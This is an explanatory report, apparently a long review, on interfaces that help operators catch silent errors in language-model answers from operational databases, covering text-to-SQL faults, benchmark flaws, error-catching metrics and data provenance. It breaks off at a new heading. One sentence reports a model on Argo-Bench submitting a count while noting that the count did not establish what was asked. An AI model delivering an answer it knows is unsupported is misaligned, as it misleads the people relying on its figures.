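# Designing interfaces for operators to check and correct language-model answers drawn from operational databases

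## How a model turns a question into a database answer, and where it goes wrong

A natural-language interface to a database lets people ask for stored facts in everyday words. In current systems, a large language model translates the question into database code, the database runs the code, and the model reports the result as a sentence. Researchers call the translation step text-to-SQL, after SQL (Structured Query Language), the language that most business databases accept. Wrong code often runs without an error message, and the resulting sentence looks just like a correct one. Whether anyone notices the mistake depends a good deal on what the interface shows beside the answer and what it lets people question or change.

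Many users of such interfaces are *operators*. An operator, such as a maintenance planner or ward manager, knows the work that a database records and acts on its answers, but often cannot read database code. Operators' questions go to an *operational database*, the live data store that an organisation runs on and constantly updates in its daily work.

Operators have good reason to want answers without going through a specialist. Mobile networks produce thousands of counters with names like "amfcc_n1_auth_request". According to Kotaru (2023), *Adapting Foundation Models for Operator Data Analytics*, specialists build dashboards for a limited number of metrics, and other staff browse those. If someone needs one user's throughput and the dashboard shows only the total, a specialist has to find the right variables, write the query and build another dashboard. Kotaru's prototype used GPT-4 to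 take plain-language questions instead. It answered 66% of 200 expert-written questions correctly, against 48% for the best earlier method. Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL*, make a similar case for aircraft maintenance, on which flight safety depends. They suggest that a chatbot for querying repair tickets and aircraft layovers could save a lot of time.

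### Seven work orders and one question

A relational database keeps its contents in tables. Each row stands for one thing and each column for one fact about it. A small plant might have a table of assets:

| Asset | Type | Site |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | pump | North |
| P2 | pump | North |
| P3 | pump | North |
| P4 | pump | South |
| F1 | fan | North |

and a table of work orders, the jobs that its maintenance crew has to do:

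| Order | Asset | Status | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | P1 | open | 2 Nov |
| W2 | P1 | open | 9 Nov |
| W3 | P2 | open | 20 Nov |
| W4 | P3 | closed | 5 Nov |
| W5 | P3 | open | 15 Dec |
| W6 | P4 | open | 1 Nov |
| W7 | F1 | open | 3 Nov |

On 1 December a planner asks how many North pumps have overdue work. If "overdue" means open and past the due date, the answer is 2. P1 has two overdue jobs and P2 has one. P3 has none, because the crew closed W4, and W5 is not due for another two weeks.

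Neither table holds the answer alone. The type and site are in one, the status and due date in the other. The *generated query*, the code that the model writes, therefore has to *join* the tables, which means pairing each work order with the asset it names. It then has to *filter* the pairs, keeping only those that meet certain conditions, and count what is left. This version is correct:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT a.asset)
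FROM assets a
JOIN work_orders w ON w.asset = a.asset
WHERE a.type = 'pump'
  AND a.site = 'North'
  AND w.status = 'open'
  AND w.due < DATE '2026-12-01';
```

The JOIN line does the pairing, and the four conditions after WHERE do the filtering. The word DISTINCT makes the database count P1 once, although P1 has two late jobs. Small changes to this code give other answers:

| Fault | What the query counts | Answer |
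|---|---|---|
| None | P1, P2 | 2 |
| Counts rows instead of pumps | W1, W2, W3 | 3 |
| Leaves out the "open" filter | P1, P2, P3 | 3 |
| Leaves out the site filter | P1, P2, P4 | 3 |
| Looks for exactly "pump" when someone typed P2's type as "centrifugal pump" | P1 | 1 |

Every one of these queries runs normally, and 3 and 1 are both plausible numbers of late pumps. A wrong answer of this sort is a *silent error*. Three different faults give 3 (leaving out the type filter or the date filter would also do so), so getting the same figure on a second attempt is weaker reassurance than it might seem.

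The last row of the table describes an *omission error*, in which the query misses records it should have counted but everything it shows is true. P1 is a North pump with overdue work, so a planner who looked it up would find no mistake and would not learn that P2 was left out.

### From question to sentence

Errors can start with an ambiguous question. "Overdue" might include a job due today, or leave out a job that is waiting for parts, and each plant will have its own rule. The planner may not think to state the rule, since everyone on site knows it. *GROUND* (2026) points out that the standard text-to-SQL tests do not score whether a query follows such company rules, for example approved metrics and required filters.

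The model then has to interpret the question using only a description of the database. This usually includes the names of tables and columns, perhaps some sample values, and a few worked examples. The description of a large database is too long to pass to the model whole. Kotaru's system covered more than 3,000 metrics, so a search step picked the 29 descriptions closest in meaning to the question and passed only those on, together with 20 worked examples. If the right metric is not among the 29, the model can only use similar ones. *PV-SQL* (2026) distinguishes between misreading the question, misreading the database, and failing to turn a correct understanding into code. The "centrifugal pump" error is a misreading of the database, because the model relied on an assumption about how people had filled in the type column that was false for one row. Dropping the "open" filter is harder to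 classify. The model may have taken "overdue" to mean only that the date has passed, or it may have interpreted the question correctly and left the condition out when writing the query.

Real company databases leave much more room for error than two tidy tables do. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes Oracle databases in which seven tables have a column called STATUS, with different permitted values, and successive generations of software have left four overlapping tables that each represent roughly a customer. Models also fill gaps by inventing column names, joins and filter values that look plausible but correspond to nothing in the database or the business (*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, 2026).

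Some mistakes in the query itself are loud. *TAHOE* (2026) draws the line by what it takes to notice them. The database rejects a syntax error, such as a function that does not exist. A semantic error runs and returns the wrong data, and finding it takes a known right answer or a person. The fullest catalogue is by Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, who sorted 4,602 wrong queries by hand into 27 types. The queries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the rates are history, but the types are still a useful map. Three of them match the pump example closely:

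- *Wrong COUNT object.* Asked how many molecules have a triple bond, the model counted rows of the bond table instead of distinct molecules. Counting work orders instead of pumps is the same mistake.
- *Improper condition.* A filter is missing, superfluous or wrong, as when the "open" or the site condition drops out.
- *Violating value specification.* The query looks for "legal" in a column whose entries read "Legal", and finds nothing.

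In a stranger case, a query looked for the fastest lap in a column that stored speeds as text, and alphabetical order puts 91.610 after 257.320. A query can even run when it names a column that doesn't exist, because SQLite, a small and very common database, treats an unknown name in quotation marks as text. On BIRD, one of the two benchmarks that Shen and colleagues used, about 26% of the errors were visible without knowing the question. Another 36% were semantic errors, which only someone who knows the question can identify, and most of the rest were in queries so wrong that they needed rewriting from scratch.

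Wrong filters seem to be the most common semantic error. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) breaks down 288 semantic errors from four text-to-SQL models, including 129 wrong filters, 44 wrong joins, 31 wrong aggregates (such as counts and sums) and 30 wrong groupings. This is awkward for operators because nothing in the answer shows that a filter is missing.

Even a correct query can return only what the database holds. If a work order's due date is empty, the order drops out of the overdue list, because SQL treats a comparison with an empty value as neither true nor false. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), from the data-agent company TextQL, tests models on the records of a simulated food-delivery business. One task asked for monthly counts of the location reports that couriers' phones had sent. The phones reported every half hour while idle, but the database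 kept only the hourly reports. Of 47 completed attempts, 46 got all twelve monthly counts wrong. GPT-6 Astra submitted its count even though it wrote that the count did not establish how many reports the phones had sent.

In the last step of the system that Sutanto and colleagues used, the model receives the question, the query and the returned rows, then writes a readable answer and marks whether the rows are enough to answer the question. This step can also introduce errors. The row-counting query correctly counts 3 overdue work orders on North pumps, but the answer is false if the model writes "3 North pumps have overdue work". If the query had looked for "Pump" with a capital letter in a case-sensitive database, the count would be 0, and the planner would read that no North pumps have overdue work, a false answer that sounds like good news.

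### How often current systems are wrong

Researchers measure accuracy with benchmarks, which pair each question with a database and a human-written reference query. The usual score, execution accuracy, is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query.

BIRD, a widely used benchmark, has 12,751 questions over 95 databases that keep the messy values of real data, according to its project page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on it. When Tomitsuka and colleagues checked the leaderboard on 24 September 2026, the best entry had 82.4%. In June, Google's Gemini-SQL2 had led with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses bigger databases, often with more than 1,000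 columns, and its most popular edition, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions. Tomitsuka and colleagues checked that leaderboard on the same day and found the best entry at 96.7%, up from 23.8% when the benchmark came out.

Specially trained models do better still. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reports scores in the mid-80s for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. The model it describes reaches 91.37% on a corrected set of BIRD questions, and 92.97% when it takes the majority result from sixteen attempts. The higher figure is level with the human score, but the comparison is loose because the people answered BIRD's original test questions.

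In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had human SQL experts check the questions and answers in the BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow benchmarks. They found faults in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries. One BIRD question concerns enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. A Spider 2.0 query swaps longitude and latitude. When Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD questions and re-scored 16 systems, scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first.

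A score of 96.7% therefore means agreement with an answer key, and quite a lot of the key may be wrong. But the audit may overstate the problem, because Jin and Zhu counted ambiguous questions as faults, and Spider 2.0's makers revised their reference queries after the audit took its copy. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* estimates a much lower rate for another set of 508 questions, with faulty reference queries for 17.5% of them. Even that rate would make it hard to compare systems a few points apart.

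Another weakness of execution accuracy is that a wrong query can return the right result by luck. *SpotIt* (2025) gives a case in which the generated query and the reference query return the same date of birth on BIRD's database but disagree on another database with the same structure. In a trial training run, Thinking Machines found that 32.8% of the queries rewarded for matching the reference result were not fully equivalent to the reference query. One of them averaged the price of single items instead of whole orders, and matched only because every order contained one item. In the pump records, W1 was the only late job for the North pumps on 5 November, so the row-counting query and the correct query would both have returned 1. A planner who checked the figure that day would have found it right, but the same query would have given a wrong figure five days later, when W2 was also overdue.

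Results on enterprise-style tests are worse, and probably closer to what an operator would see. ESQ-Bench has questions at three levels of database complexity. It reports Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy among the queries that ran, which comes close to measuring silent errors directly. Accuracy was 87.4% with about ten tables, 74.9% with about fifty and 68.7% with about 170. Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, but stronger ones would have to improve a lot on a silent error rate of nearly a third. On BEAVER, a benchmark built from real companies' data warehouses, *NIFT-SQL* (2026) reports a best result of 10.8% for agent systems with GPT-5.2, also an older model. On Argo-Bench, the best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks. Many of those tasks are much harder than counting pumps, since they involve forecasts or decisions about fraud. On the other hand, the simulated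 company's database has none of the stale duplicate tables that real ones accumulate, which the consultants on the project named as the biggest difference from their customers' systems.

The failures on Argo-Bench still look familiar. One task depended on who counted as a member of a loyalty scheme on a given day. Members whose payment failed kept their benefits for seven days and then lost them, but their contracts stayed on record for weeks. Twenty-four of the failing attempts used the contract dates to decide who was a member. Seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars.

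A good benchmark score is also a poor guide to performance on a particular database. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small fine-tuned model scored 75.8% on Spider, the older and easier predecessor of Spider 2.0, but wrote code that failed to compile for 13 of 100 questions from a real customer. Compile failures are easy to notice, but the study did not measure how many of the other 87 answers were right.

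Sutanto and colleagues argue that execution accuracy is too strict. On their aircraft maintenance database, which has only two tables, four open models from before mid-2025 scored between 18% and 24% on execution accuracy, but 69% to 82% on a softer score that gives credit for overlapping information. Part of the gap comes from harmless omissions. For example, a query that finds the repair shop with the most tickets but leaves out the number of tickets gets no credit under execution accuracy. But the softer score also gives partial credit to a query that returns four of the five correct rows, because, they argue, a language model can still write a useful answer from four. This seems wrong for an operator, since the missing row may be the aircraft that matters and the operator couldn't tell from the answer that it was missing.

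If a system answers 93% of questions correctly, about the human score on BIRD, an operator who asks twenty questions a shift would get 1.4 wrong answers on average, and fewer than one shift in four would be free of errors (0.93 to the power of 20 is 0.23). At 99%, the operator would get one wrong answer every five shifts on average. The 0.23 figure assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A model that takes "pump" to mean exactly the text "pump" may well do so every morning, and the planner would then miss P2 each time. Checking also becomes dull when errors are rare. At 99%, a person who checks every answer finds an error only once in a hundred answers, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

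### Measuring whether people catch the errors

Researchers usually test whether an interface helps by planting mistakes, or *seeded errors*, among right answers and recording which answers people reject. The *catch rate*, H, is the share of wrong answers that a person rejects, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of right answers they reject. Accepting a wrong answer is *overreliance*. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (Fekete, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which means acting on an output, from trust, which is an attitude towards the system's dependability. H and F measure what people do, so a questionnaire about trust may give different results.

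A high catch rate alone proves little, because anyone can reach 100% by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology with roots in radar work, therefore splits performance into two quantities:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The first quantity, d', measures *discrimination*, which is how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, regardless of how readily they reject answers in general. It is 0 for someone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often. The second, c, is the *rejection threshold*, which is how much evidence of a fault a person needs before rejecting an answer. A negative c means that the person rejects answers readily.

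Suppose two operators each see 200 answers, of which 40 are wrong:

| | Wrong answers rejected (of 40) | Right answers rejected (of 160) | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 32 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Second operator | 37 | 65 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.68 | −0.60 |

The two operators are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second has a higher catch rate only because they reject answers more readily, so an interface that turned the first operator into the second would have made people more suspicious but no more perceptive. That change can still be worthwhile. The second operator acts on 3 wrong answers instead of 8 but needlessly rejects 33 more right ones, which is better overall if acting on a wrong answer does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as re-checking a right one. That might be true on a hospital ward, but perhaps not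 for a routine stock count.

The balance also shifts when errors are rare. If only 5% of 1,000 answers were wrong, the first operator would reject 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones. More than four in five rejections would be needless, and the operator might reasonably become more reluctant to reject answers. An experiment in which a fifth or a half of the answers are wrong may therefore make checking look more effective than it is on a normal shift.

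There are roughly four views on how an interface should guard against silent errors. One is to link every figure to its *provenance*, meaning the calculation steps and the *source records* (the database rows on which the answer rests), so that the planner can see which pumps and work orders the 3 is based on. Another is to explain the query in terms an operator can follow and edit, so that they can spot a missing site filter, which no record would show. A third is to display a *confidence signal*, any number, colour or wording that shows how likely the answer is to be right, so that people check doubtful answers more carefully. The fourth relies less on the operator's vigilance and uses automatic checks and *approved queries*, which a responsible person has checked and stored for reuse, to stop wrong answers before anyone sees them.

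## The case for linking each figure to its source records

A planner who reads that 3 North pumps have overdue work could probably correct the figure in seconds if the screen also listed the work orders behind it. The list would show W1 and W2 on pump P1 and W3 on pump P2, so the planner could easily see that the correct count is two. People who favour linking figures to source records argue from cases like this. Operators already know which pumps stand at which site and which jobs the crew finished last week. They can use that knowledge to check rows from the work-order table, but not to check SQL.

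A planner with such a list could catch three of the four faulty pump queries:

| Fault in the query | Answer | Records behind the figure | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts rows instead of pumps | 3 | W1 and W2 on P1, W3 on P2 | P1 appears twice |
| Leaves out the "open" filter | 3 | The same, plus W4 on P3 | W4 is closed |
| Leaves out the site filter | 3 | W1, W2 and W3, plus W6 on P4 | P4 is at South |
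| Looks for exactly "pump" | 1 | W1 and W2 on P1 | None |

The clues an operator sees depend on which columns the list shows. A generated query that ignores the status column probably won't return it, and without its status, W4 looks like any other late job. So the interface should fetch the whole record, or at least the columns that people at the plant use to describe a job, even if the query doesn't use them.

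### Where, why and how

Database researchers were tracing results back to records long before language models wrote queries. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2000), in *The Why and Where of Data Provenance*, warned that copying and transforming databases usually loses the record of where a value came from and why it is there. Buneman and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, defined the two kinds of provenance separately for query results. *Where-provenance* is the location in the source database from which the query extracted a value. *Why-provenance* is the source data that had some influence on the value's presence in the result.

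If the planner asks for a list of late North pumps, the where-provenance of the name "P1" is a single cell in the asset table. Its why-provenance also includes the work orders, since P1 would not be on the list without them. A count has no where-provenance, because no cell in either table contains the answer 2. A link to a single source cell therefore works only for lookups such as "when is W3 due?".

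*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains why-provenance through *witnesses*. A witness is a set of source records that is enough, by itself, to put a row in the result. If the asset records are labelled a1, a2 and so on, and the work orders w1, w2 and so on, P1 has two witnesses, {a1, w1} and {a1, w2}, and P2 has one, {a2, w3}. Lineage, an older method, would combine P1's records into one set, {a1, w1, w2}. That set doesn't show that either work order is enough to make P1 late, which a planner would want to know because closing W1 alone won't take the pump off the list.

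*How-provenance* also records the way in which the query combined the records. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it as algebra. Multiplication means that the query used two records together, as a join does, and addition means that there is more than one way to reach the same result. The late pumps come out as:

- P1: a1·w1 + a1·w2
- P2: a2·w3

Setting every symbol to 1 gives 2 for P1 and 1 for P2, which add up to the mistaken row count of 3. If "+" instead means "or", so that 1 + 1 is still 1, each pump gets a 1 and the total is 2, the correct answer. The wrong query and the right one use the same records and differ only in how they count them.

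The planner can also use the algebra to answer what-if questions. Suppose the planner knows that the crew finished W3 last night but has not yet closed it in the system. Setting w3 to 0 turns P2's expression into 0, and the count of late pumps falls to 1. Setting w1 to 0 leaves P1 on the list, because a1·w2 is still 1. Green and colleagues proved that this works for any query made up of filters, joins, unions and column selections. The database can compute the expressions once and substitute values later, and the result is the same as running the query on the changed data. The values only have to obey the rules of a commutative semiring, which are roughly those of school algebra without subtraction.

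Two queries that always return the same answer can have different provenance, which matters more now that a model rewrites the query each time. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a query that joins travel agencies to their tours. The where-provenance of an agency's name depends on which of the two tables the query takes it from, and so does the table that the link opens. Similarly, a planner who clicks "P1" on two mornings might land on the asset table once and on the work orders the next time, although nothing about the pumps has changed. The smallest witnesses in why-provenance, those from which no record can be dropped, are the same for all equivalent queries, so they are a sensible default for the records to display.

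Operators would see marked cells or rows, probably with some explanation in words, rather than this algebra. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) describes an interface that highlights the cells behind an answer and puts the query into words. In its user study, people understood queries better with both than with the wording alone. However, the method requires a single table, and even the pump question needs two.

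### References that a program fills in

A database can trace a result to its records, but the operator reads a sentence, so something has to connect the figures in the sentence to the result. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, do this with a method called SymGen, which has three steps:

1. The model receives the data as named fields, for instance the statistics of a basketball game.
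2. It writes its text with references to fields in place of values. Where it would normally write "Portland", it writes the field name *visitor.city* between special brackets.
3. An ordinary program, a parser, replaces each reference with the value stored in that field. The link survives, so a reader who hovers over the value can see which field it came from.

The model can also write small calculations into the text, such as adding two quarter scores to get the half-time score. It never writes out the figures that come from references, so it can't miscopy them.

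This removes one source of error from the last stage of answering, but the model still writes the words around the figure. It could put the row count into a sentence about pumps, and the parser would still fill in the 3. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce "verifiable but incorrect generations".

Three of the researchers checked the links in 20 game summaries and found more than 99.5% correct for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also tried adding links afterwards, by searching the finished text for values that matched a field, but only 35% to 46% of those links were correct. A value such as 12 can occur in many fields of a basketball table, and the same would be true of most operational databases, so a system has to record the link when it writes the figure.

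Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 participants online to test whether the links help people. Each person checked four game summaries against the table of statistics, two with links and two without. The researchers put an error in some summaries by swapping one reference for another whose value was within 2 of the original, so a summary might give a team the wrong player's rebounds, for example. Participants earned a reward for each correct answer.

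With links, people took 20% less time on average to decide. They felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no more likely to find the errors.

This result is disappointing for the source-record view, particularly because hovering over a swapped figure would have shown the name of the wrong field. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues consider the result natural, since links make checking easier but do not change whether the text is right. The rise in confidence without a rise in errors caught is also slightly worrying, although 5% is small.

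Links could make a bigger difference for operators than they did in the study. The people without links had the full table of statistics in front of them, and one participant remarked that comparing the data was still possible and just took longer. An operator without links usually has no such table and would have to find the right records among thousands. Faster checking could also help operators catch more errors. Someone who needs 20% less time per check can check 25% more answers in the same time. If that person was previously checking only some of the answers, they could catch up to a quarter more errors with no change in skill. This assumes they spend the saved time on more checking, which the study did not examine.

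### Hovering over a figure to see the steps

SymGen links a figure to a field, but many figures are calculated, and the field alone won't explain them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real exchange with Google's Gemini about visitors to an online shop. Gemini reported that 31.30% of mobile users in South Africa abandoned their sessions between filling a cart and starting to pay. The sentence doesn't make clear what the 31.30% is a percentage of. The code shows that 67.3% of these users put something in the cart and 36% went on to the checkout, so the 31.3% is the difference between those two figures and is a share of all South African mobile users. As a share of those who had filled a cart, it would be about 47%. A manager who can't read code couldn't tell which was meant.

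In the system that Law and colleagues built, the model calls a fixed set of tools to build a *reference table*, rather than writing free-form code. Each row of this table is a group of sessions, such as mobile sessions from South Africa, and each column is a calculation on that group. Each cell stores the result and the steps that produced it. When the model writes its answer, it wraps each claim in a tag that identifies the cell, or part of a cell, that supports it. For the 31.30% figure, the tag lists two parts with a minus sign between them. Hovering over the figure opens a panel that shows the filters in order, the percentage that reached each stage and the final subtraction.

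A pump version would have a row for open, overdue orders on North pumps and a column for the number of different pumps. The drawback is that the model can only perform operations the tools support. Law and colleagues settled on nine operations after two months of weekly meetings with one expert analyst. An operational database would need a different set, and some questions would require operations not included in it.

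Two experiments each had 90 participants whose jobs involve data analysis. In each experiment, a third of the participants saw ten statements with no explanation, a third saw them beside Python code and its output, and a third saw them with the cited steps. All ten statements were true in the first experiment, and four were false in the second. Two of the false statements misreported a correctly computed figure, for example by changing "1,844 times higher" to "over 2,000 times higher". The other two resulted from a missing filter, for example by giving the share of traffic for all ages as the share for people aged 45 to 70. Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), then rated the chatbot's overall reliability.

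| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Cited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements, first experiment | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| True statements, second experiment | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| False statements, second experiment | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Overall reliability, first experiment | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| Overall reliability, second experiment | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

The first experiment doesn't show whether people became more discerning, because it used only true statements. A higher rating might mean that people checked the steps and found them sound, or that any explanation made them more willing to accept a statement. Code did almost as well as the cited steps, even though more than half of the people who saw it were beginners or had no coding experience, which hints at the second explanation.

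The −2.17 in the second experiment is evidence about automatic checks, which are a separate proposal from linking figures to source records. The interface had marked the false claims in red, both in the sentence and in the panel, so participants were shown where the discrepancies were. Law and colleagues chose this design to imitate a fact-checking feature in which a second model reviews the answer. But a silent error is by definition one that nothing has flagged. To test whether source records help people catch silent errors, the experiment needed a fourth group who saw the cited steps without the red.

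The people who saw code are more informative, since nobody marked the errors for them. With code and its output, participants rated true statements 2.4 points higher than false ones, whereas without any explanation they rated false statements slightly higher. So it seems that showing people how a figure was produced can help them tell true statements from false ones, even in a form that many of them read badly. Some errors were probably easy to spot, since anyone could compare "2,000" in the sentence with 1,844 in the output. One participant who had missed errors wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

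SymGen would have prevented the 2,000 error, because its parser would have inserted 1,844, but it would not have prevented the missing age filter. That omission is not easy to spot in a panel of steps either, because the reader has to notice that a line is missing. A list of records might work better, because a visitor aged 22 would look out of place among the records for a figure about people over 45.

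The study also did not measure a catch rate or false-alarm rate, because participants rated accuracy instead of accepting or rejecting answers. The results may not apply to operators, who would have to decide to hover, because participants saw the panel already open next to each statement.

### Evidence when there is no query to trace

Work orders often contain free text, such as "seal weeping again, ordered part". If the planner asks which pumps have had seal trouble, the system may give the notes to a language model to read, which leaves no SQL for the database to trace. The simplest remedy is to ask the model which sentences it used. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested three models this way on five sets of documents. When they asked the question again with only the cited sentences, GPT-4o gave an equivalent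 answer in 74% of cases and the other two in 65% and 53%. Newer models may do better, but a model's account of its own sources can't be trusted in the same way as a link computed by the database.

A method called BLIP accepts a set of sentences as evidence only if the same model, given just those sentences, returns the same answer. To find a small set, BLIP cuts the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and typically adds blocks from the top until the model returns the original answer. It then deletes sentences, singly or in growing batches, as long as the answer stays the same. Removing any one sentence from the final set changes the answer. On average, the set contained between 3% and 12% of the text, depending on the documents, and finding it cost slightly more than asking the original question. On two collections of tables with known source rows, BLIP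 found exactly those rows for at least 96% of questions.

Lin and colleagues asked eight people to rate the evidence for twelve questions about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. BLIP's evidence scored 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.1 for passages from an ordinary relevance search. The participants thought BLIP included the right amount of information in 82% of cases, compared with 21% for the search. The researchers did not measure whether participants caught wrong answers.

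That omission matters because BLIP finds evidence for wrong answers too. It checks whether the model gives the same answer again, and a model that misreads a note will probably misread it a second time. Sometimes this is useful, because a short, plainly irrelevant passage shows the reader that the answer has no support. But it can also mislead. In one example, the model was asked when a scientific paper was published, and one set of evidence was a reference-list entry for a different paper from the same year. Lin and colleagues accept that only a person can tell good evidence from bad in such cases, and BLIP can offer several sets to choose from.

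Showing only a small amount of evidence also works badly for some questions. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 alone produces the same answer but doesn't help the reader check it. Questions about what is missing from the data have the same problem. Lin and colleagues themselves recommend established database methods when the system can answer with SQL.

### Totals over thousands of rows

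The answer about late pumps draws on three work orders, but a warehouse's dispatch figure for a month might draw on forty thousand records, too many for anyone to read. Factoring the expressions helps a little. P1's can be shortened to a1·(w1 + w2), which a screen could show as one pump with two late jobs under it. *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (2020) tests this kind of grouping, along with summaries that replace the individual records with a short description. Twenty-two non-experts rated the explanations, and the summaries scored highest. But the ratings are weak evidence of how well the summaries help people catch errors, because people may like a summary that hides the record they needed to see.

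To help operators check a total, a summary should probably break it down by the columns they would think to ask about. If the total should include only dispatched orders, a breakdown of "38,900 dispatched, 1,100 cancelled" immediately shows that the status filter is missing. The first screen of a long list is less reliable because it might show only dispatched orders. Breakdowns are less useful when the mistake affects few records. For example, twelve orders from the wrong site could go unnoticed under "other".

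The basic algebra is not enough for sums, because they depend on the size of each record's contribution as well as its presence. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) extends the method by keeping each value attached to the symbol for its record. If W1, W2 and W3 need 4, 2 and 6 hours of work, the total of 12 is stored as 4 hours from w1, 2 from w2 and 6 from w3. Setting w3 to 0 then gives the total without W3, 6 hours, without running the query again. An interface could also list the largest contributions first, which would make a repair entered as 600 hours instead of 6 easy to notice.

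A figure can also accurately summarize every record behind it and still mislead. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) describes a health officer who asks for the average nitrogen dioxide level in each borough of a city. The average reflects where the sensors are, which may not be where people breathe the air. A query checker would not flag this problem, but an officer who saw the sensor locations behind the figure might notice it. This is perhaps the best example of what source records can offer that other safeguards cannot.

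### Records that should be there and are not

When the query misses P2, the "centrifugal pump", a link to the source records can lead only to P1 and its two late jobs, so if anything it makes the wrong answer more convincing.

Researchers call the missing half *why-not provenance*. It explains why a particular record did not make it into the result. *PUG* (2018) describes a working system that handles both why and why-not questions. For the faulty pump query, the full why-not explanation is short enough to write out:

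| Work order left out | Condition that excluded it |
|---|---|
| W3 on P2 | Type is "centrifugal pump", not "pump" |
| W4 on P3 | Status is closed |
| W5 on P3 | Due date has not passed |
| W6 on P4 | Site is South |
| W7 on F1 | Type is "fan", not "pump" |

A planner would see the problem in the first row. But in a real plant, the table would also contain every job the crew had ever closed, so the planner would have to ask about a specific pump, which requires already suspecting that P2 is missing. Someone who knows the plant well might sometimes suspect this, but a new planner, or an experienced one covering another site, would not.

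A shorter alternative is to list the different values that each filter rejected. For this query, the line for the type filter would read "left out: fan, centrifugal pump". Its length depends on the number of types in the database, not the number of work orders, and the planner does not need to suspect an error beforehand. The list would still be too long for a free-text column with thousands of spellings. None of the experiments described here tested such a list or any omission error of this kind, which is a serious gap given how often models get filters wrong.

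Showing the steps would also help, because records and steps help operators catch different errors. A missing filter lets in records that look wrong. A filter that is too strict leaves only correct records, but it can look wrong in the steps. For example, a planner who sees "Type is exactly 'pump'" may remember that people at the plant type all sorts of things into that column.

Answers that depend on the absence of a record are hard to link to a source, even when the query is right. If the planner asks which North pumps have no overdue work, the answer is P3 because it has no overdue work orders, so there is no record to click. The basic algebra can't express this because it has no subtraction. *ProvSQL* (2025), a system that tracks provenance for SQL queries, requires a richer structure for queries that subtract one set of records from another. That solves the mathematical problem, but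 the interface still has to show that P3 has no overdue work orders, perhaps by listing all its work orders with the reason each one doesn't count as overdue.

### Records that change after the answer

Operational databases change all day. Suppose the planner gets the correct answer, 2, at 8:00, and the crew closes W3 at 9:12. If the planner clicks the figure at 10:00 and the link reruns the query on live data, only P1 appears, and the correct answer looks wrong. A wrong answer can also look right. The query that matches exactly "pump" would have returned 1 at 8:00, which was wrong, but by 10:00 only P1 is late, so the live records seem to confirm the figure.

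The usual technical solution is to save the query with the time it ran, and to keep old versions of the records. Since 2011 the SQL standard has included tables that keep these versions. When someone changes a row, the database saves the earlier version and the period when it was current, so a query can retrieve the table as it stood at 8:00. If the database doesn't keep history, the interface can store a snapshot, a copy of the source records taken with the answer. A snapshot takes almost no storage for three work orders, but rather more for forty thousand dispatches. On a hospital ward, each snapshot is also another copy of patient data that someone has to protect and eventually delete.

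Small details can make the reconstruction inaccurate. A query that says "due before today" gives a different result tomorrow even on the same records, so the system has to save the actual date, 1 December, instead of the word "today". The answer and its source records should come from the same snapshot, because a job could close between the two fetches. Many organisations run such questions on a copy of the database that lags behind the live one. The operator then needs to know when the copy was last updated, rather than when the model replied.

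An operator who clicks a figure might want to know which records it came from, or whether it is still correct. Showing only the saved records would hide that W3 is now closed, while showing only the live records would make an answer that was correct when given look wrong. It seems best to show the saved records and mark the changes, for example "W3: open at 8:00, closed at 9:12".

### Records the reader may not see

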